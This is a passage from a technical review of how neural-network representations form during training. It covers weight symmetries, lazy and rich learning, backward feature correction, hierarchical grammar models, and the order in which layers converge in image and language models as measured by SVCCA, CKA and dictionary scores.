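Suppose the hidden activation is (1, 1) for the canary and (1, −1) for the salmon, so both units respond to both animals. If Q rotates the activations by 45 degrees, they become about (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0). One unit now responds only to the canary and the other only to the salmon, so they look like specialised bird and fish detectors, but the network's outputs are unchanged. Comparing unit 1 in one run with unit 1 in another can therefore mislead, even when the two networks have learned the same input-output mapping.

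A rotation preserves the similarity between the two activations, but stretching can change it. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises the cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8. The network's output stays the same if we also divide the first unit's outgoing weights by 3. Rotations don't affect scores such as CKA, but this kind of stretching can.

Small starting weights remove most of this second kind of freedom. Saxe and colleagues proved that networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights can differ only by a rotation, and training from small weights comes close to such a solution. In their experiment, two networks trained from small weights had different units but nearly identical similarities between items, while two trained from large weights differed in both.

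Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of weight matrices that solves a task optimally in a two-layer linear network. Among these solutions, requiring robustness to noise in the weights determines the similarities between hidden activations, because it favours small hidden activations and small weights. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not determine them.

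They also moved networks at random through the set of equally good solutions. A linear decoder (a kind of probe) that worked well on the original activations soon failed, although the network's output on the training data had not changed. Something similar may explain part of the movement in feature directions that Stecher and colleagues saw in Pythia, but the linear theory shows only that such movement is possible without a change in function.

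ReLU networks allow less freedom, since an arbitrary Q would change the output. Researchers can still reorder the units, rescale them by positive amounts, duplicate them or add units whose outgoing weights are zero, all without changing the output. More freedom remains if only the final classifications have to stay the same. Braun and colleagues adjusted a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set.

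### Lazy and rich learning

The starting weights also affect whether a network learns new hidden features at all. In the two-weight network, suppose the lower weight starts at 10, the upper weight starts at 0, and their product should be 1. The upper weight only has to rise to about 0.1, and because its correction is the error times 10, it gets there quickly, with no plateau. The lower weight moves only from 10 to about 10.0005, so the hidden activation barely changes even though the network has fitted its data.

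In this regime, called lazy learning, the network mostly reuses the features it had at random initialisation and learns how to combine them. In rich learning, also called feature learning, the hidden features change to suit the task. For instance, if the two weights both start at about 0.03, each has to grow about thirtyfold for their product to reach 1.

The balance between the layers' starting weights matters as well as their size. If the lower weight starts at 0 and the upper one at 10, nearly all the change happens in the lower weight, so the hidden activation grows from nothing. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* that rich learning can occur with larger starting weights and depends on the balance between layers. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports that suitable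 starting weights can produce lazy learning in networks of finite width and prevent it in infinitely wide ones.

Accuracy can't show whether learning was rich or lazy. Nam and colleagues trained the same network on targets of different sizes. Smaller targets make learning lazier because smaller weight changes are enough to reach them. Their richness score compares the features in the last hidden layer with the learned output, and 0 is the richest possible value. The score was 0.05 with the largest targets and 0.56 with the smallest. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases, while test accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%.

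Rich learning isn't always better. In another of their experiments, the first ten pixels of each training image revealed which digit it showed, but in the test images those pixels were random. A network trained in the usual way learned to rely on them and did badly on the test. A network in which only the last layer could learn had to use the whole image, and did better.

A single training run can also change from lazy to rich. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) analyses a simplified network in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. With large starting weights, the network first fits its training data in a lazy phase and does poorly on new data. Much later, it switches to a solution that uses few inputs and also works on new data. Some researchers use this kind of transition to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it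 does well on new examples.

A lazy network can lower its loss while its hidden layers stay close to their initial state, so a falling loss alone does not show that features are forming.

### How far the theory extends to nonlinear networks

A ReLU network behaves like a linear one as long as the same units stay active. Different inputs activate different units, so the network is like a set of overlapping linear networks with gates that switch them on and off. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) used this idea to apply the linear theory to ReLU networks, matching each one to a gated linear network with several pathways. Each pathway learns from the examples that open its gate, and its modes follow equations like those above, with extra terms for what the other pathways have already learned.

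One task had four examples and could be solved in two ways. A network could use a hint in the third input coordinate to separate the correct answers with a straight boundary, or it could use only the first two coordinates, which required a more complicated rule. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how quickly a gated network would learn each solution as the size of the hint varied, and a ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever was faster. The switch came at a hint size of about 0.82, so the ReLU network used the complicated rule for some smaller hints even though a straight boundary would have worked.

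In a harder task, the network received an item and one of three contexts, and some properties applied only in a particular context. The matching gated network had one pathway that was always active and three that were each active in two of the three contexts. Its predicted loss curve matched the ReLU network's throughout training. A version with one pathway per context learned more slowly and did not match.

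The match was less close when Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer. The theory assumes that the weights have already lined up with the modes of the data, but in the deeper network they lined up at different times in different runs. The loss curves varied across 100 runs, although the typical curves for the two kinds of network were still close. Every unit in the lower hidden layer was active for every input, so that layer acted as purely linear.

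The method also depends on finding a small number of pathways. A gated network can copy any ReLU network exactly if every unit gets its own gate, but the copy is as hard to understand as the original. Researchers have to work out the gates by analyzing the task or by grouping the ReLU network's units, which is much easier for a small designed task than for a language model.

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, took a different approach and left out most of the network's structure. They considered only two inputs and one hidden layer. Everything below that layer is a smooth function that produces an activation, and everything above it is a smooth function that turns the activation into an output. If the two activations start close together, three quantities describe their training: the distance between the activations, the distance between the predicted outputs, and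 a measure of how well those outputs line up with the targets.

Van Rossem and Saxe reproduced the training curves of deep networks with several designs after fitting two constants for each network. Small starting weights again produced a plateau, and larger ones produced immediate learning. The theory also predicts that, with small starting weights, the squared distance between two final hidden-layer activations is proportional to the distance between the inputs times the distance between their targets, so inputs with the same target should have the same final activation. With large starting weights, the final distance depends mostly on the weights' random starting values.

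The prediction worked for a 20-layer network learning XOR, a task with four inputs and two answers. Inputs with the same answer merged in this network, while only one of the two pairs merged in a two-layer network. The theory was accurate only in the later half of the 20-layer network, where the activations started close enough together. For 100 handwritten digits, the predicted distances had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, after an adjustment to make the predictions for different pairs more consistent with each other. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets.

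Both theories also leave out most of what makes a representation hierarchical. In the deeper network that Jarvis and colleagues studied, the lower hidden layer computed no nonlinear features for the upper one to build on. Van Rossem and Saxe treat all the layers below the chosen one as a single function, so their equations can describe how two activations move apart but not which simpler features separated them.

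## Backward feature correction: lower layers that improve because higher layers learn

When a network builds complex features out of simpler ones, its lower layers can keep improving because the higher layers are learning. This is called backward feature correction. It means researchers can't always follow the network's development one layer at a time, as they could if each layer settled before the next one used it.

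Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Backward Feature Correction* that higher layers build on lower ones, which they call forward feature learning. They also argue that a lower layer's first version of a feature is only approximate and improves once higher layers have learned something, which they call backward feature correction.

### A simple signal with a smaller one on top

The idea goes back to Allen-Zhu and Li's *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), which studied targets of this form:

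H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x))

F is a fairly simple function of the input. G computes something more complicated from F's output, and α is a number below 1 that keeps this second part small. As an analogy, for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, F could stand for whatever lets simple methods classify about 85% of the images correctly, and G(F) for what lets a deep network get another 11%.

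The network has two hidden layers, and a skip connection carries the first layer's activations directly to the output. Ideally the first layer learns F and the second learns G. But the training data contain only the sum H, so the network has to separate the two parts. Before the second layer has learned anything, the first layer fits as much of H as it can, including some of the composite part, so its version of F is wrong by about α.

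Suppose F is 1 for some input, G squares whatever it receives, and α is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.1 × 1² = 1.1. A first layer that fits this target alone outputs 1.1, so its error is 0.1. If the second layer now squares that output, it contributes 0.1 × 1.1² = 0.121. That leaves 1.1 − 0.121 = 0.979 for the first layer to fit, and its error shrinks to 0.021. Repeating this gives:

| Round | First layer's output | Its error | Second layer's contribution |
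|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1210 |
| 2 | 0.9790 | −0.0210 | 0.0958 |
| 3 | 1.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.1008 |
| 4 | 0.9992 | −0.0008 | 0.0998 |

Each round divides the error by about five, because a small error in F changes 0.1 × F² by only about a fifth of that error.

In real training, the layers learn simultaneously instead of taking turns like this, so the second layer has to learn G while its input is still wrong. The example also assumes that the layers divide the work correctly. With only this one input, the first layer could keep outputting 1.1 while the second outputs 0, and the sum would still be right.

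The 2019 paper proved that joint training reduces the whole network's error to about α², but it did not prove that the first layer's own feature improves, so it could not rule out this kind of compensation. The 2020 paper proved that improvement for a different kind of network.

### Why a frozen layer stays wrong

If the first layer's only mistake were to output 1.1 instead of 1, a later layer could easily adjust for it. The mistake is harder to undo when the first layer mixes in information that doesn't belong. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate this with a target that has four inputs:

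x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²]

The lower layer should learn x₁⁴ and x₂⁴, and the upper layer should use them to compute the part in square brackets. The lower layer can only produce terms up to degree four, while the bracketed part has terms of degree eight. For some data distributions, the lower layer best approximates the whole target by learning (x₁² + αx₃²)² instead of x₁⁴. The feature then wrongly depends on x₃.

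With α = 0.1 and x₁ = 1, the feature takes these values:

| x₃ | Correct feature | Lower layer trained alone | After one round of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.08 |

The correction works as before. The upper layer builds on the faulty feature, so its version of the bracketed part has an error of order α. That part is multiplied by α in the target, so the error in the network's total is only about α². Once the upper layer accounts for most of the complicated part, the lower layer gains much less by using x₃. Its feature moves to something like (x₁² + α²x₃²)², which gives the last column. The upper layer then builds on this better feature, and the process continues.

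If training freezes the lower layer before the upper one starts, x₃ stays in the feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call this over-fitting to high-complexity signals. Over-fitting usually means memorising the training examples, but here it means that a layer fits part of a pattern that is too complicated for it.

The lower layer can also compute the right total from the wrong pieces, leaving the upper layer unable to build what it needs. For example, two neurons could compute x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ as ⅕(x₁² + 2x₂²)² + ⅕(2x₁² − x₂²)². Allen-Zhu and Li solve this by giving the lower layer more neurons than the target requires. Starting from random weights, these neurons learn many different mixtures of x₁² and x₂², and the upper layer can recover the pieces it needs from the mixtures.

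### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers networks with skip connections, an activation function that squares its input, and an output that sums contributions from all the layers. The target must have the same form as the network, and the target's layers must get narrower with depth. The inputs must follow a Gaussian or similar distribution. Each level of the target must contribute much less than the level below it, a condition Allen-Zhu and Li call an information gap.

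Under these conditions, training can reach any accuracy, and the time and data it needs grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. Each layer's features approach the target's, up to a rotation of the kind that leaves a linear network's output unchanged.

The theorem also gives the error in a lower layer's features at each stage, which is roughly the contribution of the first level the network hasn't yet learned, divided by the contribution of the layer's own level. Suppose three levels contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.001. When the network has learned only the first level, that level's features have an error of about 0.1. Learning the second level reduces this to about 0.001, and learning the third removes the remaining limit. So learning at higher levels improves the bottom layer's features, even though that layer had already fitted nearly everything it could.

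The proof uses a variant of the ordinary training method that unlocks the layers one after another as the loss falls, while the earlier layers keep learning. It also adds special penalties and a one-off matrix calculation for each new layer. The allowed depth grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is only about 2.6 for a million inputs, so we can conclude little from the theorem about networks of realistic size and depth.

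Allen-Zhu and Li proved that some simpler methods fail on these targets, including two-layer networks and kernel methods, which work with a fixed set of features. They did not prove that layer-wise training fails, but they offer the argument above and report that they know of no simple alternative that works.

### Freezing the lower layers of image networks

They also compared layer-wise and joint training on two image classifiers, VGG-19 and WideResNet-34. For layer-wise training, they put a temporary linear classifier on top of the first layer, trained the two together, then froze the layer and discarded the classifier. They repeated this for each later layer. (In WideResNet, each "layer" was a block of two.) Joint training followed nearly the same schedule but let all the earlier layers keep changing.

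Layer-wise training was already worse at the second hidden layer. In moderately wide networks, adding layers after about the third did not improve it.

A related experiment measured how far down the correction reaches. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the first few layers of a WideResNet-34 together on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs. They then froze some or all of these layers and trained the rest of the network. The table shows the test accuracy of single networks:

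| Layers trained first | Those layers alone | All of them frozen, rest trained | All but the top eight frozen, rest trained | Whole network trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 79.4% | – | 79.7% |
| 3 | 41.1% | 72.9% | – | 79.9% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 72.7% | – | 79.6% |
| 9 | 67.3% | 69.8% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| 13 | 72.0% | 72.1% | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| 17 | 76.0% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| 21 | 76.9% | 76.1% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

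Freezing the first nine layers lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. With 13 or more frozen layers, the layers above them added almost nothing or made the network slightly worse. Unfreezing the top eight of the early layers recovered most of the lost accuracy, while unfreezing only the top four usually recovered much less. Freezing only the first layer lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, so that layer hardly needed correcting in this network.

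These results show that most of the early layers have to change once there are layers above them, but not why. One explanation is that the early layers over-fit to complicated signals. Another is that a layer trained to serve a simple classifier discards details that only a later layer could have used. Allen-Zhu and Li's pictures of features before and after joint training fit the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

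What a layer learns also depends on what is placed above it during training. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) trained layers one at a time, but in some versions gave each layer a small temporary network instead of a linear classifier. With only a linear classifier, the categories quickly became easy to separate in the lower layers, but progress levelled off sooner in the higher ones. Deeper temporary networks slowed improvement in the early layers but led to better later layers. The method came much closer to the accuracy of standard networks than earlier layer-wise methods had. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count it as layer-wise training, because each layer gets feedback from the temporary layers above it.

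### Reading a draft

If Allen-Zhu and Li are right, a lower layer's features at an early checkpoint are provisional. Suppose a researcher examines only the lower layer of a network that is learning the four-input target. At first, a neuron responds to x₁ and slightly to x₃. At a later checkpoint, the response to x₃ has almost disappeared because the upper layer has learned the part of the target for which x₃ was a partial substitute. The researcher can't find this cause in the lower layer's activations or in the data, which haven't changed.

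A researcher could test this by going back to the early checkpoint, freezing the upper layer and continuing to train the lower one. If the response to x₃ then persists, the correction depends on learning above. Allen-Zhu and Li did something similar with AlexNet, an older image classifier. They trained its first layer for 80 passes through the data while the other four convolutional layers kept their random weights, and the first layer's features stopped changing noticeably. When they let the other layers learn too, the first layer's features began to improve again, which shows that a layer can appear fully trained only because the layers above it have not yet learned.

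The correction may also be small. In the WideResNet experiment, the weights of the early layers had an average correlation between 0.93 and 0.97 with their values after training the whole network. Part of this similarity comes from a penalty that Allen-Zhu and Li added to keep the early layers close to their first version. The result shows that a small change is enough to reach full accuracy, but not that ordinary training makes only a small change. Even so, a similarity score close to 1 between two checkpoints doesn't mean that the remaining difference is unimportant.

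### A grammar that a network can learn one level at a time

Some hierarchies don't seem to need any correction. The best-studied example is the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) to generate artificial data with known levels. It works like a small grammar, in which each class can expand into high-level symbols in several ways, and each of those symbols can expand into lower-level symbols in several ways. The network receives only the bottom level and has to predict the class.

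Here is a version with two levels:

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | XY or ZX |
| Class 2 | YZ or XZ |
| X | ab or ca |
| Y | bb or ac |
| Z | cb or ba |

To produce an example of class 1, we might choose XY, then write X as "ab" and Y as "ac", which gives "abac". Using the other spellings, "ca" for X and "bb" for Y, gives "cabb". Each class has eight possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues call "ab" and "ca" synonyms because both stand for X and exchanging them never changes the class.

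A network could memorise all 16 inputs, but it is more efficient to learn the synonyms first. The label makes this possible even though X, Y and Z never appear in the data. We can count how often each opening pair goes with each class:

| Opening pair | Hidden symbol | Share of inputs in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ab, ca | X | 50% |
| bb, ac | Y | 0% |
| cb, ba | Z | 100% |

Synonyms have the same share, and in this example pairs that aren't synonyms have different shares. Once a layer treats synonyms alike, the next layer handles two symbols instead of four letters.

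This strategy needs enough data to reveal the differences. With m expansions per symbol and L levels, the link between a bottom-level pair and the class weakens by a factor of about √m per level, because the random choices partly average out. The noise in the counts falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, so for n classes the differences become visible at about n × mᴸ examples.

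Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed about as many examples as the formula gives. With eight classes, eight expansions per symbol, three levels and two symbols in each expansion, that is 4,096 examples out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. Two-layer networks needed an amount of data that grew in proportion to the total number of possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime, where hidden features barely change, also needed far more data.

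The advantage disappears without the correlations. In the small grammar, suppose class 1 became XX or YY and class 2 became XY or YX. Every opening pair would then go with each class half the time, so counting would give no information. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations from their larger grammars, deep networks often did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

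In trained networks, the second layer treated bottom-level synonyms alike, the third did the same for the next level, and so on. But all these layers learned to do this at about the same training set size. So a network can represent successive levels in successive layers even if the levels don't differ clearly in how much data they need.

### Why layer-wise training is enough for the grammar

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a deep network can learn this kind of grammar one layer at a time. The network needs roughly mᴸ examples, consistent with the earlier estimate.

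Each layer, starting from the bottom, is trained to predict the class from the first group of symbols only. In the small grammar, the bottom layer learns to turn "ab" and "ca" into (0.5, 0.5), the probabilities of the two classes. It turns "bb" and "ac" into (0, 1), and "cb" and "ba" into (1, 0). The same weights then apply to the second pair, so "abac" and "cabb" both become (0.5, 0.5) followed by (0, 1). The next layer receives identical activations for the two inputs and can learn the rule for XY. With limited data, the activations of synonyms are only approximately equal, and much of the proof shows that these errors don't build up from layer to layer.

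Ren and colleagues give three conditions that together make this approach work. The class has to correlate with the lower-level features, so that a lower layer can learn something before the upper layers have learned anything. The signal from the label has to be clean, which means the lower layer must not fit parts of the target that belong to higher layers. And the lower-level features must be weakly identifiable: fitting the label has to produce features that later layers can use, even if they aren't the original symbols, just as the pair (0.5, 0.5) isn't X but can be used in its place.

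The clean signal separates this result from Allen-Zhu and Li's. Once we know that the hidden symbol is X, knowing whether it appears as "ab" or "ca" doesn't help us predict the class. A layer that learns the class probabilities therefore doesn't need to distinguish the two spellings. In the four-input target, however, x₃ does help the lower layer fit the label, because it also appears in the complicated term. Ren and colleagues say that Allen-Zhu and Li's setting meets the other two conditions but lacks the clean signal, and so has to rely on backward feature correction.

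The two results are therefore compatible. The grammar proof shows that feedback from above isn't necessary on this data, but jointly trained networks may still use it. The proof also simplifies the task by matching the network's layout to the grammar's tree and keeping the nonlinear part of each layer random, so training a layer amounts to a standard regression problem with a single best solution.

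It is hard to say which case is closer to real data. Layer-wise training did poorly on photographs, which suggests that their signal isn't clean. But Ren and colleagues point out that cleanness depends on the network and the training method as well as the data. A layer with less freedom might be unable to fit the complicated part.

Extra labels can also provide a clean signal. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved that layer-wise training can learn very deep hierarchies if each example has labels for simpler concepts as well as complicated ones. A picture of a car might also have labels for its wheels and windows. The training method doesn't need to know which labels are the simple ones. But the proof requires every example to have a complete set of labels, and Daniely notes that real examples usually have only one.

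Layer-wise training also works for another family of targets, in which each layer makes the problem smaller for the next. In *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) studied high-dimensional inputs in which only some directions matter. Suppose the input has 10,000 dimensions and the label depends only on a single number, which is a polynomial function of the input's values along 100 directions. The first layer finds the 100 directions, the second computes the number, and the last turns it into the label.

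If the polynomial has degree three, the first two stages each need about a million examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A method with fixed features would need about 100 million just to learn the quadratic part of the target. The proof covers three-layer networks trained one layer at a time. In simulations, networks that trained all their layers together seemed to reduce the problem in the same way.

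### Lower features that need feedback to appear at all

In all these examples, the lower layer can learn a useful version of its features from the label alone. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where it can't, because some of the lower features have no detectable connection with the label until a higher layer has learned something else.

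Neural Low-Degree Filtering (Neural LoFi) is a simplified model of layer-wise learning. Each layer finds directions in its input that have a simple statistical relationship with the label, without using gradient descent. It keeps the strongest ones and passes them through a random nonlinear layer. The next layer repeats this on the result, so information only moves upwards.

The new version adds a pass back down through the layers. It measures how sensitive the network's output is to each upper layer's activations and condenses these sensitivities into a few scores per example. It then multiplies the label by those scores and searches the lower layer again.

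A small example shows why this helps. Let Z be a feature that the upper layer can learn, and let v and w be two hidden features in the lower layer. All three are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is y = Z × v × w. To discover that v and w matter as a pair, a layer can check whether their product goes with the label:

| Z | v × w | Label y | y × (v × w) | y × Z × (v × w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
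| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 1 |

Without Z, the average is zero, so this test could not reveal the pair, however much data it used. Multiplying the label by Z makes the connection obvious.

The small example leaves out how the network learns Z. In the full version, which Dandi and colleagues call the deep staircase, Z also affects the label in a way that doesn't depend on the hidden features. A forward pass first finds the visible lower features and then uses them to find Z. The backward pass then uses Z to find the hidden features. In their simulations with gradient descent, joint training also found hidden features that layer-wise training missed.

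This goes further than the correction Allen-Zhu and Li described, in which feedback improves a feature that the lower layer has already partly learned. In the deep staircase, the network must learn a higher-level feature before it can learn some of the lower-level ones. Anyone who examined only the lower layer's checkpoints would see new features appear but not what made them learnable.

The feedback also helped with real images. Dandi and colleagues trained both versions of Neural LoFi to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. With a convolutional network, the version with feedback needed 5,000 images to come within 0.15 percentage points of the accuracy the forward-only version reached with 50,000. It also matched or beat gradient descent on small training sets. On the largest sets, it closed about half the gap between forward-only learning and gradient descent. Dandi and colleagues chose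 the settings for all methods by test error, so the absolute accuracies are probably a little too high.

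## Which layers settle first in image and language models

Most measurements show that in image, video and language models, the layers closest to the input usually come to resemble their final state before the upper layers do. If higher layers correct the features below them, we might instead expect the lower layers to keep changing until the end of training.

### SVCCA and Freeze Training

The finding goes back to Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*. They wanted to compare a layer partway through training with the same layer at the end. Comparing the activations number by number would be too strict, because a layer can encode the same information along different directions. Their method works like this:

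1. Run the same images through both versions of the layer, so that each unit produces a list of numbers, one per image.
2. Find the directions along which each version varies most, and keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variation. The rest is mostly noise.
3. Find one direction in each version so that their values across the images correlate as strongly as possible. Then find the next-best pair, and so on. Statisticians call this step canonical correlation analysis.
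4. Average the correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear transformation turns what was kept of one version into what was kept of the other.

A few directions can account for most of what a layer contributes. In one layer with 512 units, using only the 25 most important directions gave nearly the same accuracy as using all 512.

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network, which has skip connections, on CIFAR-10. They compared every layer during training with every layer of the finished network. The lower layers approached their final state first, although this order did not hold at the very top. Lower layers also settled first in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time.

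A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the work, asked whether the order was general or came from the convolutional design, in which early layers have fewer weights. The reviewer also noticed that the scores seemed fairly low until the very end, when they jumped to 1. The final score is always 1 because the last comparison is between the finished network and itself.

If a lower layer is nearly finished, it should not need many more updates. Raghu and colleagues tested this with Freeze Training, in which all the layers start training together, then stop one at a time from the bottom. In a ten-layer network, layer 1 would stop after 10% of training, layer 2 after 20%, and so on. In the residual network, whole blocks of layers stopped together. Freeze Training took less computation than normal training and gave better accuracy on test images, averaged over ten runs.

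Erdogan, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2025), in *LayerLock*, found the same order in a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. They too sped up training by freezing layers from the bottom. For the supplement's convergence analysis, they trained a 16-layer model many times for 14,000 steps, freezing layers in some runs. Freezing tests whether a layer's later updates affect the result, which a similarity score doesn't test because it only measures how far those updates move the layer's activations.

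### Centred kernel alignment

Canonical correlation analysis gives two layers the same similarity score after any invertible linear transformation of their activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score with this property is useless when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs. Suppose we compare two 512-dimensional layers on 100 images. Each layer's 100 activation vectors will usually be linearly independent, so some invertible linear transformation maps one layer's vectors exactly onto the other's. Almost any two layers would then get a perfect score.

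Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which compares how two sets of activations arrange the inputs relative to each other. Let X and Y be tables with one row per input and one column per dimension, and subtract each column's average from its entries. Linear CKA is then:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotations and uniform scaling don't change the score, but uneven stretching does.

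Take a layer with two dimensions. The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates small things from large ones. The table shows the layer's activations at the final checkpoint and at two imaginary earlier ones:

| Input | Final checkpoint | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Horse | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Bicycle | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
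| Bus | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

Every column already averages zero. If X is the final checkpoint and Y is checkpoint A, XᵀY has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 12² + 4² = 160. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66. YᵀY has 36 and 4, so its norm is √1312, or about 36.22. The CKA is 160 / (5.66 × 36.22), or about 0.78.

Checkpoint B also scores 0.78 against the final checkpoint, but A and B score only 0.22 against each other. A exaggerates the difference between animals and vehicles, and B exaggerates size. Two states of a layer can therefore be equally close to the final one and still be very different from each other. SVCCA would score every pair in this table as 1, because each set of activations is a stretched version of the others.

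### Earlier layers settle sooner in Pythia

Diehl Martinez and colleagues used linear CKA to compare the updates from each layer's attention step and MLP with their final values in five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Earlier layers settled sooner at every model size.

Larger models also settled faster overall. After 20% of training, the average score in the model with 2.8 billion weights was about 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention. In the models with 70 million and 160 million weights, it was about 0.5. The difference is mostly because more of the later layers settled early in the larger models.

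Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all the layers of the largest model as stable by this point, which is generous. In a layer with only one feature, CKA is the squared correlation between the feature's old and new values. With a score of 0.8, the new values could include an unrelated signal half as strong as the feature. The researchers required a score of only 0.45 after 10% of training to classify a layer as converging early.

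They also looked at effective rank, which measures how many directions a layer's weights use substantially when writing to the residual stream. Attention layers that settled early tended to keep a high effective rank. With each property treated as a yes-or-no label, the correlation between them was 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. For MLP weights, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11. They did not change a layer's rank to see whether it would settle sooner, so the link may not be causal.

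Lower layers also converged earlier in a newer design. In *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.3 billion weights and used cosine similarity, instead of CKA, to compare each layer's updates with its final ones over the first 10% of training.

### Why lower layers might settle first

There is no agreed explanation for why the lower layers settle first, and *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that some of the proposed explanations contradict each other. The loss may depend more smoothly on the lower layers' weights, so gradient descent quickly finds good values for them. Alternatively, the gradients that reach the lower layers may shrink as the loss falls, so these layers stop changing whether or not their weights are good. The similarity curve could look the same in both cases.

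Upper layers may also settle later partly because they take their inputs from the layers below, so their activations change whenever a lower layer changes. Even if every layer's weights were equally far from their final values, the upper layers' activations would probably differ more from their final state, because differences accumulate from layer to layer. Researchers could test this by giving an upper layer from an early checkpoint the inputs it receives in the finished network. If its outputs were then nearly final, most of the original difference would have come from the layers below.

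The learning rate is a less likely cause. In Pythia it falls over most of the run, so all the layers change less per step near the end. This flattens every similarity curve, but it doesn't favour the lower layers.

### Why later studies seem to disagree

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, followed the 410-million-weight Pythia model through training and found that its middle layers changed most. They measured each layer's properties at each checkpoint, without comparing earlier checkpoints with the final one.

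Prompt entropy, which measures how widely a passage's tokens spread across directions in activation space, fell steadily in the middle layers during training. Curvature, the average angle by which the path through activation space turns from one token to the next, also fell in these layers. The earliest layers changed little after the initial phase of training.

These results are compatible with those of Diehl Martinez and colleagues, because a middle layer can change more than any other layer and still settle after the first layers and before the last ones.

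A layer can also change a lot, as measured by CKA, while its prompt entropy stays constant. Suppose the cat, horse, bicycle and bus in the earlier table were the four tokens of a passage. Checkpoints A and B would have the same prompt entropy, because each has 90% of its variation along one direction and 10% along the other, but the CKA between them is only 0.22.

Results also depend on which activations researchers measure. Skean and colleagues found that entropy drops in the middle layers mainly when measured after a layer's update is added to the residual stream. The updates themselves show only mild compression. Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured the updates, so their scores could miss some of this drop in entropy.

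Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, seem to disagree more sharply. They found that only the first two layers fully stabilised in Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million weights.

Leask and colleagues' method builds a dictionary from a layer's own activations. It goes through a body of text and approximates each activation from a few already in the dictionary. If the error is too large, the method adds the new activation to the dictionary and labels it with the passage and token it came from. To compare two checkpoints, they divided the number of labels that appear in both dictionaries by the number that appear in at least one.

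They did this every 10,000 steps for every layer except the last. The first two layers reached a score of 1 during the last third of training, and no other layer did. But at the second-to-last checkpoint, each layer still scored lower than the one below it. The order was therefore the same as with CKA, and the disagreement is about how close the later layers had come to their final state.

There are three likely reasons for it:

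- **The score is stricter.** Two dictionaries of 1,000 entries that share 900 of them score 900/1,100, or about 0.82. A small change in one activation can also push it over the error threshold, which then affects what else joins the dictionary.
- **The models are smaller.** Diehl Martinez and colleagues found early settling in nearly all layers only in larger models, and Leask and colleagues tested none above 410 million weights. In the smaller models, CKA also showed later layers settling slowly.
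- **The activations differ.** The dictionaries describe the residual stream, while Diehl Martinez and colleagues applied CKA to each layer's own updates.

Running both scores on the same activations at the same checkpoints would show how much each reason contributes.

The dictionary score has one clear advantage. Leask and colleagues took five copies of GPT-2, an older language model, which had started from different random weights. They tested how often each score correctly matched a layer in one copy to the same layer in another:

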